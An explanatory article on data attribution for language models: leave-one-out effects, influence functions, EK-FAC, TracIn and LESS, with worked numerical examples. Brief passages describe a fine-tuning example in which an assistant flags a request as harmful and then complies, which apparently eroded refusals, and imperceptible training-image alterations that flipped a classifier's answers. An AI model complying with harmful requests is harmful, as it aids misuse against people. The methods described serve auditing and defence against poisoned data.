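# Finding the training examples that most affect a model's behaviour: data selection methods and their limits

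## Training examples, gradients and what it means to affect a model

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a model. In the related practice of data selection, a developer scores a pool of candidate examples, then trains on the highest scorers or leaves them out. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) splits every attribution problem into a behaviour to explain, a unit of training data to credit with it (a token, an example or a whole dataset) and a measure that links the two. The behaviour, often called the query, can be one answer, a set of answers, or a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

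Engineers use these methods to debug a model that gives strange answers and to decide what goes into a training set. Safety researchers use them to look for data that has damaged a model or might do so. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a training example from the data used to fine-tune OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, in which the assistant notices that a request is harmful, adds a disclaimer and then complies. Two gradient-based methods each ranked this example as the strongest influence on the model's answers to many sensitive questions, most of which looked nothing like it. A search by similarity had missed it. Li and colleagues were looking for a case of this kind, so their finding shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

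### How a model learns from an example

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For a chat model, a training example is usually a prompt with an answer. The loss on the example measures how improbable the answer is under the model. Each token adds the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Developers often count only the answer's tokens, as Li and colleagues did, because the model has to produce answers, not prompts.

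The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each parameter. Together these numbers give the direction, and the steepness, of the parameter change that would most quickly raise the loss on the example. A training step moves the parameters the opposite way:

new parameters = old parameters − η × average gradient over a small batch of examples

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Every example updates the same parameters, so a step that makes one answer more probable also slightly changes the probabilities of answers to quite different prompts. Data attribution tries to measure these changes.

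Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning continues on a much smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with answers for the model to imitate. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and makes that answer more probable relative to the other. Refusal training, which is part of these later stages, teaches a model to decline harmful requests by including such requests in the data with a refusal as the desired or preferred answer.

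### The model with the example and the model without it

"This example affects that behaviour" is a claim about two models, of which usually only one exists. Train one model on the full dataset and another on the same dataset minus the example. The effect of the example is the difference between them:

effect of example *z* on query *q* = loss on *q* after training without *z* − loss on *q* after training with *z*

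A positive number means that removing *z* made the query less probable, so *z* had supported it. Statisticians call this the leave-one-out effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces it to work on "case deletion diagnostics" from 1982. The definition applies to any kind of model, however it learns, which is a large part of its appeal.

Measuring this effect for every example in a dataset of *n* examples takes *n* + 1 training runs. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that typical training sets contain millions to billions of examples, and few organisations can afford to train a leading model even once.

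The count also assumes that training is deterministic, but two runs on identical data generally produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the batches vary. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that this noise often outweighs the effect of a single example. In their experiments, it was rare for a training example to have a consistent effect on a test example across runs. Averaging over repeated runs helps, but Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

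Measuring true leave-one-out effects takes many training runs, even with a small model and dataset. Li and colleagues measured them for 50 examples from a training set of 1,024 text sequences, using GPT2-small, which has 124 million parameters. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on the full set and 50 models, each with a different example removed. All runs with the same seed shared the same starting parameters and batches, so the missing example was the only difference. This took 2,550 training runs, and covering all 1,024 examples would have taken 51,250.

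Because of this noise, an example's effect can be defined in two ways. It can mean the effect on one particular model, with every random choice held fixed, or the average effect on models that the same procedure produces. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) studies the single model, where the effect of a deletion is a definite number that a method can in principle predict perfectly. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the trained model as a random variable and studies how its whole distribution changes when an example is removed. An auditor investigating one misbehaving model probably wants the first definition. Someone choosing data for a future run needs the second, because they can't know the run's random choices in advance.

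Testing the effect of each training example separately would not be enough, even with unlimited time, because examples act together. Suppose a training set contains two identical examples that teach a model an obscure fact, and the model answers a question about it correctly 10% of the time if it has seen neither copy and 90% of the time if it has seen one or both. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing both lowers accuracy by 80 percentage points. In the terms that Hammoudeh and Lowd use for data in general, neither copy is necessary and either is sufficient.

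Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove that every example with a duplicate has a leave-one-out value of exactly zero for an idealised learner that needs only one example from each group of interchangeable ones. In real training, a second copy still has a small effect, so the value is only close to zero. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes two copyright owners with nearly identical data, each of whom would earn almost nothing if paid by leave-one-out value.

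Adding up individual effects can give a total that is too low or too high. Removing either of the two copies from the full set has an effect of 0, so the sum is 0, but removing both has an effect of 80. Adding either copy to a set with neither has an effect of 80, so the sum is 160, but adding both also has an effect of only 80. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes the second error as double-counting, and it explains why the top-scoring examples are so often near-copies of each other. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages an example's contribution over all the orders in which the data could be added, which gives each copy 40 points, for the correct total of 80. Computing it exactly can require a training run for every possible subset of the data.

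Leaving out many examples at a time reduces the number of models that must be trained. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a method, due to Feldman and Zhang, that trains a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and then compares, for each example, the models trained with it and those trained without it. On a standard set of 50,000 images, this took 4,000 models instead of the 50,001 needed to leave out one image at a time. The method quickly stops working for groups of examples as they get larger. The chance that a random subset omits all of ten given examples is 0.3 to the tenth power, about six in a million, so probably none of the 4,000 models was trained without the whole group.

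### Cause, forecast and resemblance

A developer whose chatbot flatters its users may want to know which training examples caused this. That is a causal question about an existing model and a fixed dataset, and the developer can test an answer by removing those examples and retraining. Another developer wants to predict which examples in an unused pool would make a model flatter its users, and can test the prediction by adding them and training. A third searches the pool for text that contains flattery, which is a search for resemblance and requires no training.

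People often confuse these three questions, partly because one score can be used for all of them, but the answers can differ. With the duplicates, cause and forecast differ because removing one copy from the full set has no effect, while adding it to a set that has no copies would have a large one. A forecast also depends on the model that training starts from. Flattering text, for example, resembles flattery even when the model has nothing left to learn from it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Influence* that an example can score high on a trait and still teach the model almost nothing, because the model would have given much the same answer anyway.

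In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) directly tested the gap between text that causes a model to learn a fact and text that merely resembles the fact. They trained one small language model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that supported certain facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. They kept the 261 facts that only the first model had learned, so they knew that the removed text mattered. They then used an influence score to rank sentences for each fact. On average, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and another 66% mentioned just one.

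The remaining 81% are not necessarily errors. Sentences that name only one of the two are far more common and may well shift the model's guesses, and for rarer names the researchers had removed those sentences too. But some of the result does look like an artefact, because about a fifth of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a proper verb, like a newspaper dateline. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to a scaling step in the score that favours very short texts.

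Li and colleagues compared how relevant training examples look with how much they affect the model. They had a language model grade, from 1 to 5, the apparent relevance of the top-ranked training example for each of 1,000 queries to OLMo-3-7B. They also measured how much one extra training step on the top-ranked examples raised the probability of the original answer. A method that compares internal representations scored higher than an older gradient method on relevance (2.83 to 2.49) but much lower on effect (0.144 to 0.546). The test of effect somewhat favours gradient methods, since a gradient score roughly predicts what one training step will do. Still, a reader who judged the two methods by how relevant their examples looked would have chosen the one with the smaller measured effect.

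The distinction matters most when high-scoring examples look harmless. A content filter checks for resemblance to harmful text, so it could miss an example that makes a model less likely to refuse.

### Scores, retraining and the two measures

Researchers can't measure the true effect in practice, so they compute a score as a proxy. Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect from gradients and curvature, which describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises as the parameters change. Gradient similarity ignores most or all of the curvature and measures whether a training step on the candidate would move the parameters in a similar direction to a step on the query. The remaining methods use hidden states instead of gradients. These are the vectors that a model computes inside its layers as it reads a text. A candidate scores high if its hidden state is close to those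 of a reference set, a small collection of examples of the behaviour, or lies far along a direction associated with a trait. Hidden states take much less computation to obtain than gradients. On 1,000 training examples, Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds for influence functions and 57 seconds for the simplest score based on hidden states.

Researchers follow much the same procedure whichever score they use. They choose a query, score every candidate, remove the top of the ranking (or remove the bottom, or keep only the top), retrain the model and measure its behaviour. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, the training data contain deliberately falsified facts in which, for instance, Canada replaces Italy. The test removes the ten top-ranked examples for each name, retrains the model and counts how often it still gives the false answer. A fair comparison removes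 the same number of examples in every arm, because a smaller dataset usually means fewer training steps, which alone can change a model.

Researchers usually measure refusal by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The name comes from research on prompts designed to trick models, but researchers also use it when the test requests don't try to trick the model. The rate depends on which requests are in the test and on who or what decides whether a reply counts as an answer, so rates from different papers are seldom comparable.

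If someone already knows which examples a method should find, say because they mixed bad medical advice into good, they can use a different measure, the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen example the method should find scores higher than a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. If two bad examples score 0.9 and 0.4 and two good ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the bad example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

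A high AUC can make a method look better than it is when the examples being sought are rare. With 100 bad examples among a million good ones, an AUC of 0.99 means that the average bad example still has about 10,000 good ones ranked above it. The AUC also measures how well a ranking agrees with labels, not with the results of retraining. Kowal and colleagues, who had labels and also retrained, observed that some examples were more misaligned than others with the same label and produced models with more of the unwanted trait.

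## Influence functions: estimating the effect of removing an example

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. It uses calculus to find how the trained model would respond to a tiny change in an example's weight, rather than to the example's deletion. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd observations can distort an estimate. Frank Hampel described the "influence curve" of an estimate in 1974, and Dennis Cook and others used related measures to find influential observations in linear regressions. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to modern machine learning by reducing the computation enough to use it on image classifiers and spam filters.

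### Deriving the formula

Let *L* be the average loss over all *n* training examples, and suppose that training has found the parameters that minimise it. At a minimum the loss has no slope, so the gradient of *L* is zero. Now give one example, *z*, slightly more weight by adding a small multiple ε of its loss:

*L* + ε × loss on *z*

The minimum moves a little, by an amount Δ. At the new minimum the gradient of this new total must again be zero. Moving by Δ changes the gradient of *L* from zero to about *H*Δ, where *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of *L*. The extra weight adds ε times the gradient of *z*. The two must cancel:

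*H*Δ + ε × (gradient of *z*) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε × *H*⁻¹ × (gradient of *z*)

The inverse Hessian, *H*⁻¹, undoes multiplication by *H*. This gives the shift in the parameters, but the developer wants the change in the query. For a small shift, that is the dot product of the shift with the query's gradient. Dividing by ε leaves the influence function:

influence of *z* on *q* = −(gradient of *q*) · *H*⁻¹ (gradient of *z*)

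Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/*n*. The two minus signs cancel:

loss on *q* without *z* − loss on *q* with *z* ≈ (1/*n*) × (gradient of *q*) · *H*⁻¹ (gradient of *z*)

The factor 1/*n* is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Many papers drop it, along with the minus sign, and call what remains the influence score. A positive score then means that the example supports the query.

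The mean of a list of numbers is a one-parameter model on which the formula is easy to check. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4, which minimises the average of half the squared distance to each number. The Hessian of this average is 1, and the gradient for the last number is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 10 will shift the mean by −6/5, from 4 to 2.8. The true mean of the other four numbers is 2.5. The predicted shift is in the right direction but 20% too small, because the formula extrapolates from an infinitesimal change to removing a fifth of the data. With 1,000 numbers, the shift would be only 0.1% too small.

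Of the three factors, the example's gradient describes how the example pulls on the parameters. Koh and Liang point out that examples with a high loss pull hardest, so outliers can dominate a model. An example that the model already predicts with confidence has a gradient near zero and gets a low score. Deng and colleagues list this "low-loss penalty" among the criticisms of the method, since the loss may be low precisely because the model learned so much from the example. The query's gradient shows which parameter changes matter for the query. The inverse Hessian represents what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points.

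### Why curvature can reverse a ranking

Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient for a query is (0.8, 0.6). Training example A has the gradient (1, 0), so a gradient step on it changes only the first parameter. Example B has the gradient (0, 1), so a step on it changes only the second. The plain dot product with the query's gradient gives A a score of 0.8 and B a score of 0.6, so A ranks first.

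Suppose now that the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them. The inverse Hessian divides the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 1. A's score falls to 0.8/4 = 0.2 while B's stays at 0.6, so B now ranks first. The two examples have gradients of equal size, but the total training loss rises four times as steeply along the first parameter, so A shifts the optimum only a quarter as far as B does. The query is more sensitive to the first parameter, but not by enough to make up for this.

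High curvature along a parameter direction usually means that many training examples depend on that direction. Dividing by the curvature lowers the scores of examples that affect features shared across the dataset, such as common grammar, and gives relatively more weight to rarer, more specific directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes this correction as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that broadly disturb the model.

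Curvature can even change the sign of a score. In a real network the parameters interact, so the Hessian has nonzero off-diagonal entries. If its rows were (5, 2) and (2, 1), A would score −0.4 despite its dot product of 0.8. Extra weight on A lowers the first parameter. The second parameter then rises twice as far, which limits the increase in loss on the other data but raises the loss on the query.

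Koh and Liang found such reversals in a simple classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. When they included it, many of those training images turned out to be harmful, because the model treated them as quite unlike the test image.

They also used the scores to explain a model's errors. They trained a model to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing most of the young children who had not returned. This left only four children, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children. Its coefficients didn't reveal why, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But when they computed influence scores for a misclassified child, the four children in the training data scored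 30 to 40 times higher than any other patient.

In another experiment, they used influence functions to alter one training image for each of 591 test images, so slightly that a person could not see the difference. This flipped the model's answer on 335 of the test images. The change moved the network's internal representation of the training image about as far as the typical distance between an image and the centre of its class. A person inspecting the images would have missed the cause, but might have found it by comparing internal representations.

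### How neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique optimum, that the Hessian is invertible, and that the change in the data is small. These assumptions hold for logistic regression with a standard penalty on large parameters, but each can fail in a neural network.

Developers rarely train a network to an optimum. They stop early to save money or avoid overfitting, when the gradient of the training loss is not yet zero. If they then delete an example and continue training, the model changes mostly because it has trained for longer.

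The Hessian of a large network usually has no inverse, because many combinations of parameters can change without affecting the training loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, and the formula would have to divide by it. Away from an optimum, the curvature can also be negative, and the formula then gives the wrong sign. The usual remedy, which Koh and Liang adopted, is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction.

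Damping makes the calculation possible, but it can also change the ranking. With λ = 1, A and B from the example above score 0.8/5 = 0.16 and 0.6/2 = 0.30, so B still ranks higher. With λ = 10, they score 0.057 and 0.055, so A ranks first again, as it did with the plain dot product. The order switches at λ = 8. A large enough λ outweighs the curvature, so an influence function with strong damping is close to gradient similarity. Deng and colleagues note that there is no clear way to choose λ without knowing the true effects.

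The assumption of a small change is the most reliable one for a single example, because one example among millions has almost no weight, but it fails for groups. Koh and Liang had left the influence of a whole subpopulation as an open question. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added the next term of the approximation, which includes interactions between the removed examples, and estimated the effects of removing groups from linear models more accurately.

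Finally, a network has many solutions. The formula describes a small change to the existing solution, but retraining from scratch may produce a very different one for reasons unrelated to the deleted example.

### What the formula computes instead

These failures led some researchers to call influence functions in deep learning fragile. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explained them differently in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, splitting the gap between an influence estimate and true leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three parts arise because influence functions estimate something other than leave-one-out retraining. The formula starts from the trained model rather than from scratch, damping holds the parameters near their old values, and training had not finished. The other two are calculation errors, which come from treating a curved response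 as a straight line and computing the inverse only approximately. The first three parts made up most of the gap in everything they tested, from small classifiers to a two-layer language model.

They then defined the question that the formula does address, and called its solution the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. To compute it for the removal of *z*, start from the trained model and minimise:

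(mismatch with the trained model's own predictions) − (1/*n*) × (loss on *z*) + (λ/2) × (squared distance from the trained parameters)

The first term penalises any change in the model's outputs on the training data. For a language model, this means training on the probabilities the model already gives instead of the actual next tokens. The second term makes the model worse at *z*, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. Without the second term, the trained model's parameters would already minimise the objective exactly, even if training had not finished. The model therefore doesn't need to have reached an optimum, and because of the penalties there doesn't need to be a single global solution.

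Applying the same derivation to this new objective gives the same influence formula, except that the Gauss-Newton Hessian, with λ added to its diagonal, replaces the Hessian. The Gauss-Newton Hessian accounts for how the loss curves as the model's outputs change, but treats the outputs as a linear function of the parameters. Its curvature is never negative in any direction, so with damping it always has an inverse. Researchers had already been using it as a convenient approximation to the Hessian.

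Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, for five networks that classify handwritten digits, and compared influence estimates with three kinds of ground truth. The correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining from scratch, from −0.28 to 0.51 for retraining from the trained model, and from 0.81 to 0.99 for the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

The low figures are probably partly due to noise, since removing a randomly chosen digit has almost no effect to predict. The high figures are less surprising than they look, because the formula is defined as the first-order estimate of the PBRF. They still show that the straight-line approximation and the approximate inverse lose little accuracy when only one example is removed. When Bae and colleagues removed more examples, the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply.

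An influence score therefore estimates how the existing model would change if someone made it slightly worse at one example while holding everything else as steady as possible. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for most uses, such as finding mislabelled data, and may even be preferable to retraining, which mixes in the effects of longer training. Sindlinger and colleagues count this departure from retraining among the method's theoretical limitations. Both positions are reasonable, because the estimate may be enough for someone auditing one model, but the PBRF does not define what a future training run would produce.

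### Making the inverse affordable

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. Even for GPT2-small, that makes about 15 quadrillion entries, which take up about 60 petabytes of storage. The compute needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

Koh and Liang avoided constructing the matrix explicitly. For each query, they used iterative methods to compute *H*⁻¹ × (gradient of *q*) once, then took the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient. These methods only require multiplying *H* by vectors, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. But an accurate result can take thousands of iterations, and the whole process must be repeated for every new query.

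*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) replaced the iterations with an approximation of the matrix that is easy to invert. Other researchers had developed this approximation, called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), to speed up training. It simplifies the Gauss-Newton Hessian in three steps.

1. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own, smaller matrix.
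2. Within a layer, the gradient for one token is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC records how the inputs vary together and how the output gradients vary together, and treats the two as independent. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of 16 trillion entries with two that have 17 million between them.
3. It finds the directions along which each small matrix has no interactions (its eigenvectors), combines them, and measures the curvature afresh along each combined direction. This corrects part of the error from the second step.

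Once a gradient is expressed in these directions, multiplying it by the inverse only requires dividing each coordinate by its curvature plus λ, as it did for A and B. The fitting takes a lot of compute, but it happens once per model, and all later queries reuse the result.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, timed influence estimates on a small language model with about 1.6 million parameters in the layers they analysed. Scoring 500 candidates for one query took 914 seconds with an accurate iterative method and under 4 seconds with EK-FAC, after 70 minutes of initial fitting. At those speeds, EK-FAC takes less total time from the fifth query on. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.61 with the accurate method's, compared with 0.22 for the plain dot product of gradients. These figures don't measure how well any of the methods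 predicts the effect of retraining without an example.

Grosse and colleagues ran EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in any earlier application they knew of had 300 million. They checked EK-FAC against the PBRF, and it did about as well as the slow iterative method and better than the dot product. They did not test how well the PBRF captures what happens in training, and they expected it to miss abrupt changes, such as the formation of a complex new circuit inside the model.

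Grosse and colleagues also had to hold the attention layers fixed and compute influence only through the multilayer perceptrons, the other main type of layer. Even when the inverse is fast to compute, the method still needs the gradient of every candidate, and computing those for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining itself. They reduced this computation by searching only part of the corpus and by compressing the query vectors so that dozens of queries could share each candidate's gradient.

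It is unclear how much the third step of EK-FAC helps. Sindlinger and colleagues, who worked with compressed gradients, found no clear improvement from it and left it out.

### Sampling instead of inverting

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, estimates influence without the Hessian. The method starts from the trained parameters and repeatedly adjusts them. Each step combines a pull towards lower training loss, a pull back to the starting point and random noise. Along the way, the method records the model's loss on every candidate and every query. A candidate's score is the covariance of its loss with the query's, so it scores high if the two losses tend to rise and fall together.

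This works because the parameters vary most in the directions where the training loss rises most slowly. In the example with A and B, the first parameter would have a variance of 1/4 and the second a variance of 1. A's loss depends only on the first parameter, so its covariance with the query's loss is 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2, and B's is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The inverse Hessian gave the same scores. Kreer and colleagues prove that in well-behaved models the covariance reduces to the classical formula when there is enough data, and that the pull back to the starting point acts as damping. In a neural network, the covariance also captures effects of the loss's shape that second derivatives miss. It doesn't require the model to be at an optimum, so it can be computed at any point in training, and it works for any type of layer.

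Their largest language model, Pythia-2.8B, had roughly a nineteenth as many parameters as the largest that Grosse and colleagues used. To measure speed, they scored 400 text sequences against 18 queries, using 2,000 steps of wandering. On the largest models, their method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, mostly because it skips the fitting. This advantage depends on the task being small, because each step requires a pass over all the candidates and queries. EK-FAC becomes the better choice when many queries can use the same fit. On a small image classifier, EK-FAC was about five times faster.

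The method's weak point is its sampling, because nobody can be sure that a few thousand steps properly explore the surroundings of a large network. The results also depend on the noise and pull settings, which have no agreed values. The method matched EK-FAC in retraining tests on images but did worse on a small language model, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to poorer sampling. In their conference slides (2026), they gave the limits as models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens of data, and listed how to choose the settings as an open problem.

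### From a fine-tuned model back to pretraining data

All the versions so far assume a single round of training, but a chat model goes through several. Grosse and colleagues took many of their queries from a chat assistant but computed the scores on models that had only been pretrained. Their results therefore concern how the model became able to give an answer, not why the assistant gave that answer over another.

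Applying the ordinary influence formula directly to a fine-tuned model and a pretraining document ignores that the document affected the model before fine-tuning did. The formula can't be used at all if fine-tuning replaced the model's output layer, for instance to turn it into a classifier, because the new model has no next-token loss.

Bao and colleagues, building on earlier work with smaller models, follow the effect through both stages. They assume that fine-tuning minimises its own loss plus a penalty, (α/2) × the squared distance from the pretrained parameters. A shift in the pretrained parameters then drags the fine-tuned ones along with it. The resulting score has two inverse curvatures:

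(gradient of *q*, fine-tuned model) · (fine-tuning curvature + α)⁻¹ × (pretraining curvature)⁻¹ × (gradient of *z*, pretrained model)

The formula's terms, from right to left, describe how the pretraining document shifts the pretrained parameters, how the rest of the pretraining data limit that shift, and how fine-tuning then reverses part of it. The whole shift remains in directions where the fine-tuning loss has no curvature, but only a tenth remains where that curvature is nine times α. Bao and colleagues compute both inverses with EK-FAC.

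Ordinary fine-tuning includes no such penalty, so the formula depends on the two sets of parameters being close anyway. Bao and colleagues checked two pairs of models and found that fine-tuning had moved the weights by at most 8% of their original size. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, because a small change in the weights doesn't show that the model behaved as if it had been trained with the penalty.

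They tested the method on BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, by asking it factual questions and looking for sentences that state the answer. With weak damping, the two-stage score found these sentences more often than a gradient dot product, the one-stage score or a search for shared words. With stronger damping, the differences among the gradient-based scores nearly vanished, as the arithmetic for A and B suggests. Even the best result was far from perfect.

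In a case study with the larger model dolly-v2-3b, Bao and colleagues asked where fortune cookies originated, and the model answered China. The top-ranked Wikipedia article is on the right topic but contradicts that answer. It says that the cookies are not a tradition in China and that a very similar one was made in Kyoto, Japan, in the 19th century. The article's relevance is also weak evidence that the score works, because Bao and colleagues had first narrowed the candidates to texts that resembled the query.

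## Gradient similarity: TracIn, LESS and compressed gradients

Influence functions need the curvature of the training loss, which takes a lot of compute to calculate. Gradient similarity mostly avoids this by estimating only how much the loss on the query would fall if the model took one training step on an example now. This takes just two gradients, and it works for examples that no model has trained on yet.

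### The effect of one training step

For a small change in the parameters, the loss on a query *z*′ changes by roughly the dot product of its gradient with that change. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight slope:

loss on *z*′ after the step − loss on *z*′ before ≈ (gradient of *z*′) · (change in the parameters)

A plain training step on example *z* changes the parameters by −η × (gradient of *z*), where η is the learning rate. Substituting this gives:

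fall in the loss on *z*′ ≈ η × (gradient of *z*′) · (gradient of *z*)

Training on *z* improves the model's performance on *z*′ if the two gradients point in similar directions, worsens it if they point in opposite directions, and leaves it unchanged if they are at right angles.

Suppose a model has one parameter, currently 0, the loss on *z* is half the squared distance to 1, and the loss on *z*′ is half the squared distance to 2. The gradients are −1 and −2, so their product is 2. With η = 0.1, the formula predicts that a gradient step on *z* will reduce the loss on *z*′ by 0.2. The step moves the parameter to 0.1 and reduces the loss on *z*′ from 2 to 1.805, a fall of 0.195. With η = 1, the formula predicts a fall of 2, but the actual fall is 1.5. Making the learning rate ten times larger therefore makes the error a hundred times larger, from 0.005 to 0.5.

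Real training steps are usually small enough for the approximation to be accurate. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared predicted and actual changes in loss for 100 test images at every step of training a small classifier of handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978. They had lowered the learning rate for this model, which makes the approximation more accurate.

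### TracIn: adding up the steps

The TracIn method adds up these effects over a whole training run. Its ideal form would measure the loss on the query after every training step and credit each change to the example used in that step. These credits would add up exactly to the total fall in the loss, unlike leave-one-out effects. If two examples were identical, the first to appear would get most of the credit, whereas leave-one-out would give both zero.

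The ideal form is impractical, because it requires knowing the query before training starts. Training on batches also mixes the effects of many examples. Garima and colleagues therefore used the dot product, which can be computed separately for each example in a batch, and evaluated it only at saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

TracIn score = sum over checkpoints of η × (gradient of *z*) · (gradient of *z*′)

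The formula assumes that training uses each example once between checkpoints, and that the gradients at a checkpoint are close to those at the step that used the example.

The choice of checkpoints affects which examples TracIn ranks highly. In one test, Garima and colleagues gave false labels to a tenth of the images in a training set and scored each image's influence on itself. A mislabelled image tends to score high because little else in the data would lead the model to predict that label. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained over 80% of the false labels, compared with under 50% for influence functions computed on the same final layer. An early checkpoint was better at finding mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one at finding trucks, probably because the model learned these classes at different times. Using only the final model can give noisy scores because its gradients are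 tiny.

The checkpoint version of TracIn ignores the order of the training examples, so two copies of an example get the same score wherever they appeared. Garima and colleagues suggest that this is in a sense an improvement, because another run would shuffle the data differently. Ignoring the order makes sense when predicting the effect of an example on a future run, but when auditing an existing model, the order is part of what caused the model's behaviour.

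### What later training does to an early step

TracIn credits an example with the fall in loss at the moment of the step, and doesn't track whether later training preserves that gain. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, build on a formula that does. After the model trains on an example, every later step multiplies what is left of the resulting parameter change by:

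1 − η × (curvature of the loss on that step's batch)

Examples A and B from the discussion of curvature show how much later training steps can change an example's effect. A changes only a parameter with curvature 4, and B changes only one with curvature 1. The dot products of their gradients with the query's gradient are 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, each later step leaves 60% of A's change and 90% of B's. After ten steps, 0.6% of A's change and 35% of B's remain, so B's remaining effect on the query is more than 40 times as large as A's.

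This decay also explains where the inverse Hessian comes from. If the model trains on A at every step, the remaining effects of those steps add up to 0.1 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 0.25, which is 1 divided by the curvature. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.2, A's influence score. The same sum for B gives 0.6. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (Liu and Yang, 2024) proves the general version for a model that has reached an optimum and trains on the example at every step with a constant learning rate. Under those conditions, an influence function counts only what remains of each step's effect, while a gradient dot product counts the full effect.

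The decay comes from the other training data. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text about quantum computing. Its influence lasts if few similar texts follow, but if many do, it makes little difference to the final model, which would have learned much the same thing from the later texts.

Dropping curvature can make the scores much worse. Li and colleagues computed scores from the same stored GPT2-small gradients with and without a curvature correction, then checked how well the scores predicted the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. The rank correlation was 0.31 with the correction and 0.06 without it. On their test of one extra training step with OLMo-3-7B, the results were 0.55 with the correction and 0.41 without it. This second improvement is surprising because the dot product already predicts the effect of one step.

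One possible reason is that the dot product favours examples with large gradients, whatever the query. When Liu and Yang tried to trace leaked personal details to their source, several gradient-based scores were repeatedly high for texts that contained tokens with large gradients. Retraining without such tokens sometimes barely changed the parameters. They also prove an upper bound on TracIn's error that grows with gradient size.

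### LESS: choosing data for a future run

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted TracIn to choose fine-tuning data for a particular skill. They had a pool of about 270,000 examples of instructions with answers, and a small reference set for each skill, such as 285 exam questions covering 57 subjects. The method has six steps:

1. Train the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, and save a checkpoint after each pass.
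2. During this warm-up, train only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's frozen weights. For the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2, the adapters have 135 million parameters, so each gradient is about a fiftieth of its full size.
3. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of every candidate and convert it into the step that the Adam optimiser would take.
4. Compress each result to 8,192 numbers by random projection.
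5. Compute the cosine between the candidate's step and the average gradient of the reference examples for each subject. Weight it by the learning rate and add up the four checkpoints.
6. Give each candidate its highest score across the subjects, and keep the top 5% of the pool.

TracIn requires checkpoints from the training run, but that run can't start until someone has chosen the data. The warm-up, a short run on random data, provides substitute checkpoints. Because the last step takes the highest score across subjects, an example can qualify by helping with a single subject, even if it does nothing for the other 56.

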